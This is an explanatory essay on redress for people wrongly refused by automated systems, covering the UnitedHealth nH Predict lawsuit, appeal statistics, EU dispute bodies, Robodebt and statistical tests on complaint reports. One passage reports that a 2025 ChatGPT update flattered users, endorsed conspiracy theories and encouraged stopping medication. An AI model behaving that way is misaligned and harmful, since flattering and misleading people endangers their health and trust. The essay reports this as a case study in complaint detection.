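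The estate of Gene Lokken is suing UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over coverage decisions that few patients challenge. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. The 2023 complaint blames nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care they need. It alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals, and that the company knew only about 0.2% of patients ever appealed.

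If one patient in 500 appeals, the outcomes of those appeals are very weak evidence about the other 499, so they don't establish the "90% error rate" that social media posts have drawn from the first figure. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. Its Optum division calls it a guide that helps inform families and care providers about the help a patient may need, as Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

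No court has decided who is right. The judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue, because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for and how the company's AI review board oversaw it, but allows the company to withhold the data, rules and source code.

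The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a defence on 1 September, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The defence, set out in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), is the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set December 2027 as the expected date for the case to be ready for trial. Both dates may slip because the court asked the two sides in September to propose new deadlines.

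*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests to enter skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those. NaviHealth processed half of all the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals. These figures are about admission decisions, not naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient needs to stay.

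### What deters people

Many people do not know that they can object. In a Commonwealth Fund survey published in 2024, more than half of the insured Americans whose insurer had refused care a doctor recommended said neither they nor the doctor had challenged the refusal. Among people who had not challenged a billing error, the most common reason was that they weren't sure they had the right.

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) sorts the burdens of dealing with public agencies into three kinds. People have to learn what they are entitled to, gather documents and fill in forms, and put up with the stress and loss of dignity involved. An unexplained refusal makes it harder for them to learn what they are entitled to.

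Operators can reduce some of these burdens at little cost. In 2015, Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli reported on an experiment with 35,050 American taxpayers who had failed to claim a tax credit despite an earlier notice. Another letter led many to claim, and a simpler letter or one that made the amount more prominent led even more to do so. Attempts to reduce the perceived stigma or hassle had no such effect. Claiming a credit is easier than disputing a refusal, but the experiment suggests that operators should send a short reminder before the deadline for requesting a review.

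The people who ask for a review are not a random sample, either. Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard found in a 2022 study of property tax in Cook County, Illinois, that minority homeowners were less likely than white homeowners to appeal their assessments, less likely to win, and got smaller reductions when they won. Suppose 15% of wrongly refused applicants in the invented lender's larger group ask for a review, but only 5% in the smaller group do, and reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see. The lender would correct 168 of 1,600 errors in the larger group and 49 of 1,400 in the smaller group, which already had the higher error rate.

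Having to ask repeatedly also wears people down. Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the head of a nursing home chain who helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". Such a resident would lose the care by missing one deadline. An operator should therefore prevent its software from overturning a successful review until the person's circumstances change.

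### What the lender corrects, and what its reversal rate means

If 10% of the lender's 30,000 refused applicants ask for a review, and the 3,000 it wrongly refused are no more likely to ask than the others, staff reopen 3,000 files, 300 of which are wrong refusals. If reviewers correct 70% of these, a higher share than in prior review because applicants bring evidence, they correct 210, or 7% of all wrong refusals. Even perfect reviewers would correct only 10%, because the other 2,700 wrongly refused applicants never asked.

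Better notices can help more than better reviewers. In the earlier example, when the lender told applicants which facts it had used, staff reopened 1,950 files, 600 of them wrong refusals. If reviewers still corrected 70% of the wrong refusals they saw, they would correct 420, twice as many, with a third less work.

The reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes, would triple from 7% in the first case (210 of 3,000) to 22% in the second (420 of 1,950), ignoring any people whom reviewers approve by mistake. Only the letters improved, and the model made the same 3,000 errors in both cases, but a manager who saw the rate jump might conclude that the model had got worse.

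Medicare Advantage's high reversal rates have several possible explanations. The inspector general suspects that the first decisions were bad. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. The insurers' association AHIP complains that the inspector general ignored such administrative reasons for refusals, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's). KFF adds in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) that insurers may give in to keep a case from going to an outside reviewer, since losing there hurts a plan's public quality rating. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal.

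These explanations call for different responses, such as a better model, a clearer application form or closer supervision of whoever makes the first decision. A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the refusals are sound or that reviewers look at the score and agree with it.

The operator can narrow down the explanations by having reviewers record why they changed each decision: new evidence, a wrong fact, poor judgement by the model, or goodwill. It also needs to check decisions that people did not ask it to review. The lender could have staff reassess a random 400 of its 27,000 uncontested refusals, which would take about 200 hours at 30 minutes each. If they found 40 wrong ones, the lender could be fairly confident that between 7% and 13% of the uncontested refusals were wrong, or roughly 1,900 to 3,500 people.

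## Complaints and remedies outside the organisation

Of the 3,000 applicants the lender wrongly refused, 300 asked for a review, and reviewers still refused 90 of them. Those 90 need an outside body with power over the lender, or at least some influence on it. What they can get and how long they will wait depend on which body they choose.

| Route | Who may use it | Cost to the person | Time | What it can order |
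|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (EU) | Anyone who thinks an operator has misused their data | Free | News of progress within three months; large cases take years | Corrections, changes to the system, a ban or a fine, but usually no compensation |
| Financial ombudsman (UK) | Customers whose complaint the firm has rejected or left unresolved for eight weeks | Free | Usually months | Corrections and compensation, which bind the firm if the customer accepts |
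| Platform dispute body (EU) | Users of online platforms | Free in practice | Normally up to 90 days | Nothing binding |
| Court | Anyone with a legal claim | Court and lawyers' fees, and often the other side's costs after a defeat | Often years | Compensation, and orders to stop a practice or retake a decision |
| Group action | An organisation or a few people acting for everyone affected | Usually nothing in advance, though a funder may take a share | Often years | The same as a court, for the whole group |

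### What each route can do

A supervisory authority can make an operator change its system, which helps people who apply later as well as the person who complained. Complaints often take a long time, partly because cross-border cases go to the country where the company has its European base. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), received more than 2,000 complaints about online platforms in 2025 and had to forward most of them to Ireland. The French drivers waited six years for the Uber fine, and fines go to the state.

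The European Commission's case against Meta illustrates what a regulator can achieve. The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and provisionally found in October 2025 that people appealing against a decision on Facebook or Instagram could not explain why they disagreed or send evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promises legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Reporting illegal content, which took 11 to 20 clicks, must take no more than two. These changes are useful for future users but do not decide the appeals that people lost in the meantime.

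An ombudsman decides individual cases. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can tell a lender to correct a credit record or pay compensation, and a customer who disagrees with the decision can reject it and go to court. Like a complaints desk, the service deals better with an error in one customer's file, such as a record merged with someone else's, than with a biased model. Ombudsmen for public agencies can often only recommend a remedy.

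Going to court rarely makes sense for one refused applicant. Suppose the invented lender wrongly refuses someone, who then borrows €10,000 elsewhere for four years at an interest rate three percentage points higher. The average balance is about €5,000, so the extra interest comes to about €600. Three hours with a lawyer who charges €200 an hour would cost the same amount.

Specialised tribunals are cheaper in some countries, and one has ruled on this kind of decision. In March 2018, Finland's equality tribunal found that a lender had discriminated against an applicant, according to the British policy institute Chatham House. The lender had relied on statistics about other people's defaults, sorted by gender, first language, age and place of residence, rather than on the applicant's own payment record. The tribunal banned the method, which protected other applicants too.

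A group action can make small claims worth pursuing. If all 3,000 wrongly refused applicants lost €600 each, their claims together are worth €1.8 million, enough to pay for lawyers and an expert. The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue over breaches of listed EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. Some countries require each person to join before they can receive compensation, but an organisation that only wants to stop a practice does not need anyone to join.

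### How the EU's platform dispute bodies perform

Few of these routes have enough published figures for outsiders to judge them. The best documented is Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It covers people whose posts a platform has removed or whose accounts it has suspended, and people who reported a post that the platform left up. Platforms automate much of this moderation, and people can lose their income when their accounts are suspended.

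Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute with an online platform to an independent body of their choice, certified by a national regulator. Both sides must deal with the body in good faith, but it can't impose a result, and users can still go to court (European Commission, *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*). By September 2026 there were eleven such bodies, all free to users (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*).

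Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) contains the largest set of figures. The Centre, which is certified in Ireland, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit. It made about 10,300 decisions, taking 65 days on average. In the 2,907 cases where it could look at the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% for posts that platforms had removed and 63% for posts they had left up.

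In the other 7,378 cases, or 72%, the platform did not supply the content. The Appeals Centre then makes a "default decision" in the user's favour without examining the content. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. Users sent in more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100.

Default decisions make reversal rates hard to compare. If the Appeals Centre counted them as reversals, its rate would rise from 59% to 88%, although it would have reviewed no more posts. User Rights, a body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, a comparison of five bodies by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives both figures. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest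 in showing that the system is worth having, but their figures on compliance are unfavourable to it.

Platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, with close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. Users got their post or account back, or got the content they reported taken down, in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. The Appeals Centre has no consistent data on compliance. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups about harmful posts, and knows of only a handful that a platform carried out.

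The system works best when a platform corrects its decision early. User Rights shares the complaint with the platform at the start, and 35.8% of its completed cases ended there because the platform corrected the decision. That share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another, so a user's chance of an early correction depends heavily on the platform.

Very few people take their complaint to an outside dispute body. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that by February 2026 users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own appeal systems, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. That leaves roughly 115 million unsuccessful appeals. Even if the dispute bodies had received 100,000 cases in total, that would be fewer than one for every thousand unsuccessful appeals.

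People who report illegal posts seem to do worse with internal appeals than the average suggests. In a test by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, platforms had removed only 57% of the illegal content it reported after it had used every remedy. Its success rate in internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, according to Arimont's (2026) parliamentary question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

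Sullivan and colleagues, who write from experience with an industry group of platforms, blame the fees. The idea behind Article 21 of the DSA drew on a laboratory game by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which an outside dispute body made platforms' decisions more accurate. The body's rulings were binding, and complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. The DSA made rulings non-binding and fees optional. Users choose the body, so none can charge while others are free. Hungary's regulator abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

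The platforms have a point about the evidence, since the experiment did not test the EU's current system. A platform also saves no money by deciding a case well if it pays whether it is right or wrong. But a fee would deter people with good cases as well as bad ones, and it would not make Meta hand over files. The more serious fault is that a platform can withhold the content, lose by default and ignore the result.

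During the negotiations, experts feared that making every ruling binding would amount to a private court system. A narrower fix would be to make only default decisions binding, unless the platform supplies the file or goes to court within a month. This would give platforms a reason to cooperate. An external study for the EU, summarised in the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, also concluded in November 2026 that the mechanism works but depends on cooperation. The Commission is now evaluating the whole law and aims to finish by November 2027.

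### Proving a case against an opaque system

The dispute bodies can decide in the user's favour when a platform sends nothing. In court, the person suing normally has to prove that the operator did something wrong and that this caused them a loss. That is very hard when they can't see how the system works, but the law has several ways of making it easier.

Courts sometimes accept secrecy itself as grounds for a claim. A Houston school district used an algorithm called EVAAS to identify ineffective teachers, whom it could then dismiss, and the developer kept the algorithm's workings secret. In May 2017 a federal court let the teachers' claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. They did not have to show that any score was wrong. The district settled and stopped using the system. The SyRI ruling rested on similar reasoning, but the argument does not always succeed.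 In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, whose method was also secret, as long as the score did not decide the sentence.

Discrimination law can shift the burden of proof. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, Danish women could show only that they earned less than men on average, because nobody outside the company could tell how it calculated pay supplements. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. EU law now has similar rules on sex and race discrimination in services such as lending. If the invented lender's two groups of applicants were ethnic groups, a court would probably expect the lender to justify the gap between their error rates. But the applicants would first need these figures, which is another reason to publish error rates by group.

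A person can occasionally produce the evidence without help. An applicant to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, was rejected, applied again with the same details except for a later date of birth, and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the company, alleging that its software automatically rejected older applicants. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 rejected applicants.

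The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes furthest. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Suppose that an app which uses a neural network to calculate insulin doses recommends far too much, and the patient collapses:

1. The patient shows the court enough to make the claim plausible, such as the dose log and the hospital record.
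2. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.
4. If the manufacturer complies but the case is still too technically complex for the patient to prove without excessive difficulty, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The patient must still show that what the court presumes is likely.
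5. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example by proving that the patient entered the wrong weight.

This is a sensible way to handle complexity, since the patient doesn't have to explain how the network works and the manufacturer can't win just because nobody can explain it.

However, the directive does little for most people affected by these decisions. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan, and discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. The claim is also usually against the manufacturer, not the operator that relied on the software. A patient whose health worsened after software wrongly refused treatment might try to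 use the directive, but would have to argue that the software was unsafe, not just wrong about the insurance.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that could have helped with more of these cases. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that an operator's or provider's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission intended it for cases such as discriminatory recruitment. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

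Someone refused a loan has to rely on national law, discrimination law and the GDPR, which lets people claim compensation for breaches of data protection rules. The person must prove the breach and the loss it caused. A wrong refusal is not automatically a breach. If the lender used accurate data, explained its decision and offered a review, it may have broken no rule even if its model was badly weighted, and a court may have no grounds to award compensation.

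### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, did not rely on a neural network or a trade secret, yet the people it harmed waited years for a remedy. From July 2015 the government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the government issued a debt.

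Suppose a student earned nothing for 13 fortnights while receiving benefits, then worked for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. The tax office would record A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. The student had reported everything correctly, but would have to find old payslips to show it.

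The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Terry Carney, a law professor who also sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, says in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the department's own data showed steady fortnightly earnings for only 7% of the people concerned. In late 2014, government lawyers had doubted that averaging income was lawful. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

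People who appealed to the tribunal began to win in 2016, and on 8 March 2017 Carney gave the first of five rulings that explained why the debts were unlawful. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, later counted at least 424 tribunal cases decided against averaging, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Each win cancelled the debt of the person who had appealed, but the department kept using the rule for everyone else.

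The department could quietly reject the tribunal's reasoning because the tribunal's first level sat in private. An appeal by the government would have made the rulings public, so not appealing protected the scheme. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Carney estimates that the tribunal dealt with only five in every 10,000 debts.

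Reaching the Federal Court took even longer. A woman sued in February 2019, but the government cancelled her debt that May, just before the hearing, which left the court nothing to decide. It cancelled the debt in the next case too, but refused to pay interest on money it had already taken, so that case continued. The government lost in November 2019, which ended the scheme 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

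By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts, worth about $1 billion.

A group action that began the same month produced a further $112 million in 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, with legal costs included in it. Before those costs were deducted, it came to less than $300 for each person who had paid.

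The Royal Commission's 2023 report brought out thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen, and these supported a much more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two group members applied to reopen the settlement, and in June 2026 the court replaced it with a new one worth up to $548.5 million on top of the first. Of that, $475 million is for compensation, including $35 million for the company that funded the litigation.

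People who had repaid money can take a fixed $1,750 without proving anything. Others can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury, but may have to wait until July 2028. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill as a result of the death of a partner or someone else close to them, if the debts contributed to that death.

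The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than $2.4 billion, about the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. The government had expected the package that included the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years.

An operator with an interpretable model still needs to provide redress. Anyone could have explained Robodebt's rule in a sentence, and hundreds of people persuaded a tribunal that it was wrong, but they had no way to make a ruling in one case apply to others. Countries could make this possible by publishing tribunal rulings and requiring an agency that loses on a general point either to appeal by a deadline or to apply the ruling to everyone. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations were meant to stop officials ignoring such rulings again.

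### Remedies for people who never complained

Chatham House observes that systems built on individual complaints deal better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many. An ombudsman who accepts only customers who have already complained to the firm could help at most the 90 people the invented lender's reviewers turned down, or 3% of those the lender wrongly refused.

The Robodebt refunds worked differently, because the government knew from its own records whom it had charged and how much. Under the 2026 settlement, however, only people who registered by 15 May 2026 can receive anything, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The court's order returns any leftover money to the government. Some registration is hard to avoid when payments depend on how much each person suffered, but the fixed $1,750 payment required no evidence, and the government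 already had the data to identify who qualified.

A ban on a method, like the Finnish tribunal's, protects future applicants without their having to do anything, but gives nothing to those already refused. Some financial regulators can do both. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority can require firms to go back through past cases, find the customers they harmed and compensate them.

Such an order would require the lender to reassess all 30,000 refusals. At 30 minutes each and €40 an hour, this would cost €600,000. If staff caught half of the errors, they would find 1,500 people, more than seven times as many as the lender's own reviews had helped. The cost per person found would be €400, less than the €600 in extra interest that each might have paid elsewhere.

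The order would also have to specify what those people receive. A loan offer two years late does not help someone who has already borrowed at a higher rate, so the lender should pay them the difference. But the lender may not know what they paid, and some will have gone without the loan. A fixed sum for everyone, with the option of proving a larger loss, would at least compensate people who no longer have the paperwork.

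## Feedback tools and how to find patterns in reports

A regulator will order a lender to reassess 30,000 old loan refusals only if it suspects a fault. Feedback tools such as report buttons, surveys and incident forms can give the regulator grounds for suspicion, because they collect reports from people who could not prove that their own refusal was wrong.

### Running a report channel

Refused applicants may not realise that a report, unlike a request for review, does not oblige anyone to look at their case again. They may press "Report a problem", wait for an answer and miss the deadline for requesting a review. The confirmation page should explain the difference and let them send the same text as a request for review with one click. If an applicant writes "please look at this again" in a report, staff should pass it to the reviewers even if the applicant has not requested a review.

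The operator can find patterns later only if it stores the right details with each report.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The decision concerned | Staff can open the file, and five reports about one refusal count once |
| The version of the software | A fault that began with an update becomes visible |
| The dates of the decision and the report | A burst of reports on one day may come from a campaign |
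| The person's group, if they agree to give it | The operator can compare the group's share of reports with its share of applicants |
| The person's own words | They may describe a fault that nobody thought to test for |
| What the operator did about it | Anyone checking the channel can see whether reports lead to changes |

The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, so a European lender may have to ask for explicit consent and accept that some people will refuse.

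If 1% of the hypothetical lender's refused applicants send a report, it gets 300 a year, or about six a week. One person can read them all. That person should be able to open an investigation and should not answer to the team that built the model.

A feedback form should ask specific questions. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed clinicians' comments on software that drafts notes of their consultations, and found that many of the comments had nothing to do with safety. "Which fact about you did we get wrong?" will probably produce more useful answers than "Tell us about your experience".

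Every report should then end in a recorded outcome. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the team behind Hyperscribe, an AI tool built into a medical records system, linked each of 107 comments from late 2025 to an investigation. Possible outcomes included a fix, a question back to the clinician, a request for a new feature, and "customer education", which meant the tool had worked as designed. One fix enabled the software to distinguish past medication orders from current ones. A lender should track how often its staff choose an outcome like "customer education", because it is the easiest way to close a report.

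### What shows only across many reports

Suppose the lender updates its software, and in the next two weeks 40 people report a refusal. Most say that the lender approved them last year and nothing has changed. A reviewer who opens any one file sees high spending and a plausible refusal. But 18 of the 40 have accounts at the same bank, which serves only 6% of applicants, so the lender would expect two or three. The bank has changed the format of its statements, and the new software counts transfers to savings as spending.

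Public complaints sometimes work the same way without a formal channel. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it now flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suggest that likes and reposts served as a rough count of how many people had the problem. Complaints about a fault that affects a few hundred loan applicants will not spread that widely.

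Dai and colleagues argue that a reporting system needs a way to combine reports and a commitment to act on the result. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from combining those complaints, although academics have found worrying trends in them. This assessment may be too harsh, since the bureau has long said that complaints inform its supervision of banks. VAERS, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, is designed to find patterns. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate.

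Who runs the reporting channel also matters. An operator can look up the file behind a report and fix the software, but it can also ignore what it learns. A consumer group can go to the press or to court, but it sees only what people send it.

Incident databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI monitor mostly collect news events involving any AI system. A buyer can use them to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, but not whether one lender's model treats a group badly. The OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* treats the whole Uber case as one incident, and its AI-generated summary places the suspensions in the Netherlands, although the case began with drivers in France.

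### Comparing reports with the population

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding harmed groups from individual reports. Whoever uses it must know each group's share of the reference population, meaning everyone the system could have harmed, such as all of a lender's applicants. They then test whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of that population. Any excess counts when β = 1, but with β = 1.5, a group that makes up 20% of applicants would have to send more than 30% of the reports.

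Setting β above 1 allows for the possibility that some groups report more readily than others. A group's report-to-incidence ratio is its number of reports divided by the number of its members whom the system harmed, so its reporting rate is its rate of harm multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is at most *b* times the average for the whole population, a group whose reporting rate is β times the average is harmed at no less than β/*b* times the average rate. For example, with β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the group is harmed at no less than 1.4 times the average rate. The value of *b* cannot be determined from the reports alone, so someone has to assume one and defend it.

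### The lender's first 100 reports

Suppose a group makes up 20% of the lender's applicants but sends 32 of the first 100 reports. If its members reported at the same rate as everyone else, the lender would expect 20 reports from them, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. The actual number is three standard deviations higher. Chance alone would produce 32 or more in about one in 320 samples of that size.

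That would be strong evidence if the lender had planned to look once, at one group. Suppose instead that it checks 20 groups every month on that month's new reports, with a limit that a group with no real problem crosses by chance once in 320 checks. It makes 240 checks a year, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 53%. Checking a running total does not solve this, because with enough reports the total will eventually pass any fixed number of standard deviations by chance.

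A sequential test allows the lender to check after every report. Dai and colleagues give one that flags a group when its number of reports reaches this limit:

> βpt + √(βp(1 − βp)) × √(2.07 × t × ln(k(2 + log₂ t)² / α))

Here *t* is the number of reports so far, *p* is the group's share of the population, *k* is the number of groups, and α is the accepted risk of ever flagging any group that does not exceed β times its share. For one group, with β = 1 and α = 5%, the limit after 100 reports is 20 + 0.4 × 38.9, or about 35.6. The lender would need 36 reports from the group to raise an alarm, so 32 is too few. If the group kept sending 32% of reports, it would cross the limit after about 175 reports, seven months into the year. Watching ten groups instead of one raises the limit at 100 reports only from 36 to 38.

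With small numbers, this version's 5% guarantee is only approximate. A stricter version replaces the 0.4 with 0.5 and needs 40 reports out of 100.

Another version of the test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with €1 and keeps betting that the next report will come from the group, at odds that are fair if the group sends exactly β times its share. If the group sends no more than that, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most one in 20. The test therefore flags the group when the gambler has €20, or €200 if the test covers ten groups.

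All of these guarantees concern a group's share of reports, not why it is high. A group that makes up 20% of applicants would file 32% of reports if its members were about 1.9 times as likely to report as other applicants, since 20 × 1.9 = 38 and 38 / (38 + 80) is 32%. The choice of reference population can also create an excess. If the group accounts for 30% of refusals because more of its members fail the lender's criteria, and only refused people report, the lender should expect about 30 of every 100 reports to come from the group, which is close to the 32 it received.

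An alarm is therefore a reason to reassess a random sample of refusals inside and outside the group, but it is not enough evidence to accuse the lender of discrimination.

### Tests on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues replayed the reports that VAERS received in 2021 about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm. They set β at 2, assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. The approximate test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 reports, on 22 February, the betting test after 61, on 23 March, and the strict test after 69, on 28 March. Studies later confirmed that young men were most at risk. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, whereas in 2021 doctors' accounts of individual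 cases raised the suspicion.

The mortgage test is closer to the lender's situation and much less encouraging. The researchers used real applications to three large US lenders in 2019 and looked for groups whose members were refused unusually often despite low debts relative to their income. Nobody had collected reports, so the researchers simulated them for 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. With β = 1.2 and financially healthy applicants the most likely to report, the betting test needed 638 reports on average, and the groups it flagged first had 1.7 times the average risk. With β = 1.8, the betting test needed more than 16,000 reports.

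Reports from people whom the lenders had good reason to refuse made the tests faster but less reliable. When applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to report, the approximate test with β = 1.6 raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had a risk only 5% above the average.

At 300 reports a year, the invented lender would take more than two years to collect 638. It has the files, so it can find a gap between groups much sooner by reassessing refusals every month. The test is more useful to an outside body that cannot see the files but receives reports about a model that several banks use. Reports help the lender mainly because they can reveal faults it has not thought of, such as the misread bank statements.

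### How report channels fail

The people with the most to report may stay silent. Suppose wrongly refused applicants send reports at the same rates as they asked for reviews in the earlier example, 15% in the larger group and 5% in the smaller one. The lender gets 240 reports from the larger group and 70 from the smaller one, so 23% of reports come from the smaller group. If that group makes up 20% of applicants, its share of reports looks normal, although the lender wrongly refuses its eligible members almost four times as often. Operators should never treat a lack of reports as evidence that a system is fair. They can survey a random selection of refused applicants, by phone as well as online and in the languages they speak.

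Organised reporting can make a group's share of reports look unusually high. Suppose a group sent 32 of 100 reports, but 12 of them came from members of one campaign on a single evening. Without those 12, the group sent 20 of 88 reports, when about 18 would be expected. The sequential test assumes that reports arrive independently, so the lender should run it with and without the 12. The lender should still read them, because people who have suffered the same wrong have good reason to organise.

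Feedback can also be used to punish people, as when Uber's software deactivated drivers over low customer ratings. Ratings of a person need the same safeguards as any other evidence against that person. Reports about a system should never count against the people who send them, or applicants will soon stop sending them.

Often, though, reports lead to no action. Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that YouTube's own recommendations were disproportionately responsible. YouTube responded publicly but, as Dai and colleagues note, never disclosed whether it had changed anything. An operator can prevent some of this by deciding in advance how it will respond to an alarm. The lender could commit to reassessing 200 refusals within two weeks of an alarm and publishing the result.

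### The US rule on federal AI

US federal agencies must collect feedback on their "high-impact" AI under M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB). AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must let end users and the public submit feedback "where appropriate", and must use it in their decisions about the AI. Suggested methods include surveys, public hearings and watching people use the system. Besides collecting feedback, agencies must give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

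Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results from 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in every required field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, but five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. The memo still applies, and in October an inspector general used it to assess the US tax agency and found that two of five high-impact uses had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026).

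Agencies can avoid the feedback duty in several ways. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations. An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact. Agencies labeled only 445 of the more than 3,600 uses they reported for 2025 as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Department of Energy removed the label from two uses in April.

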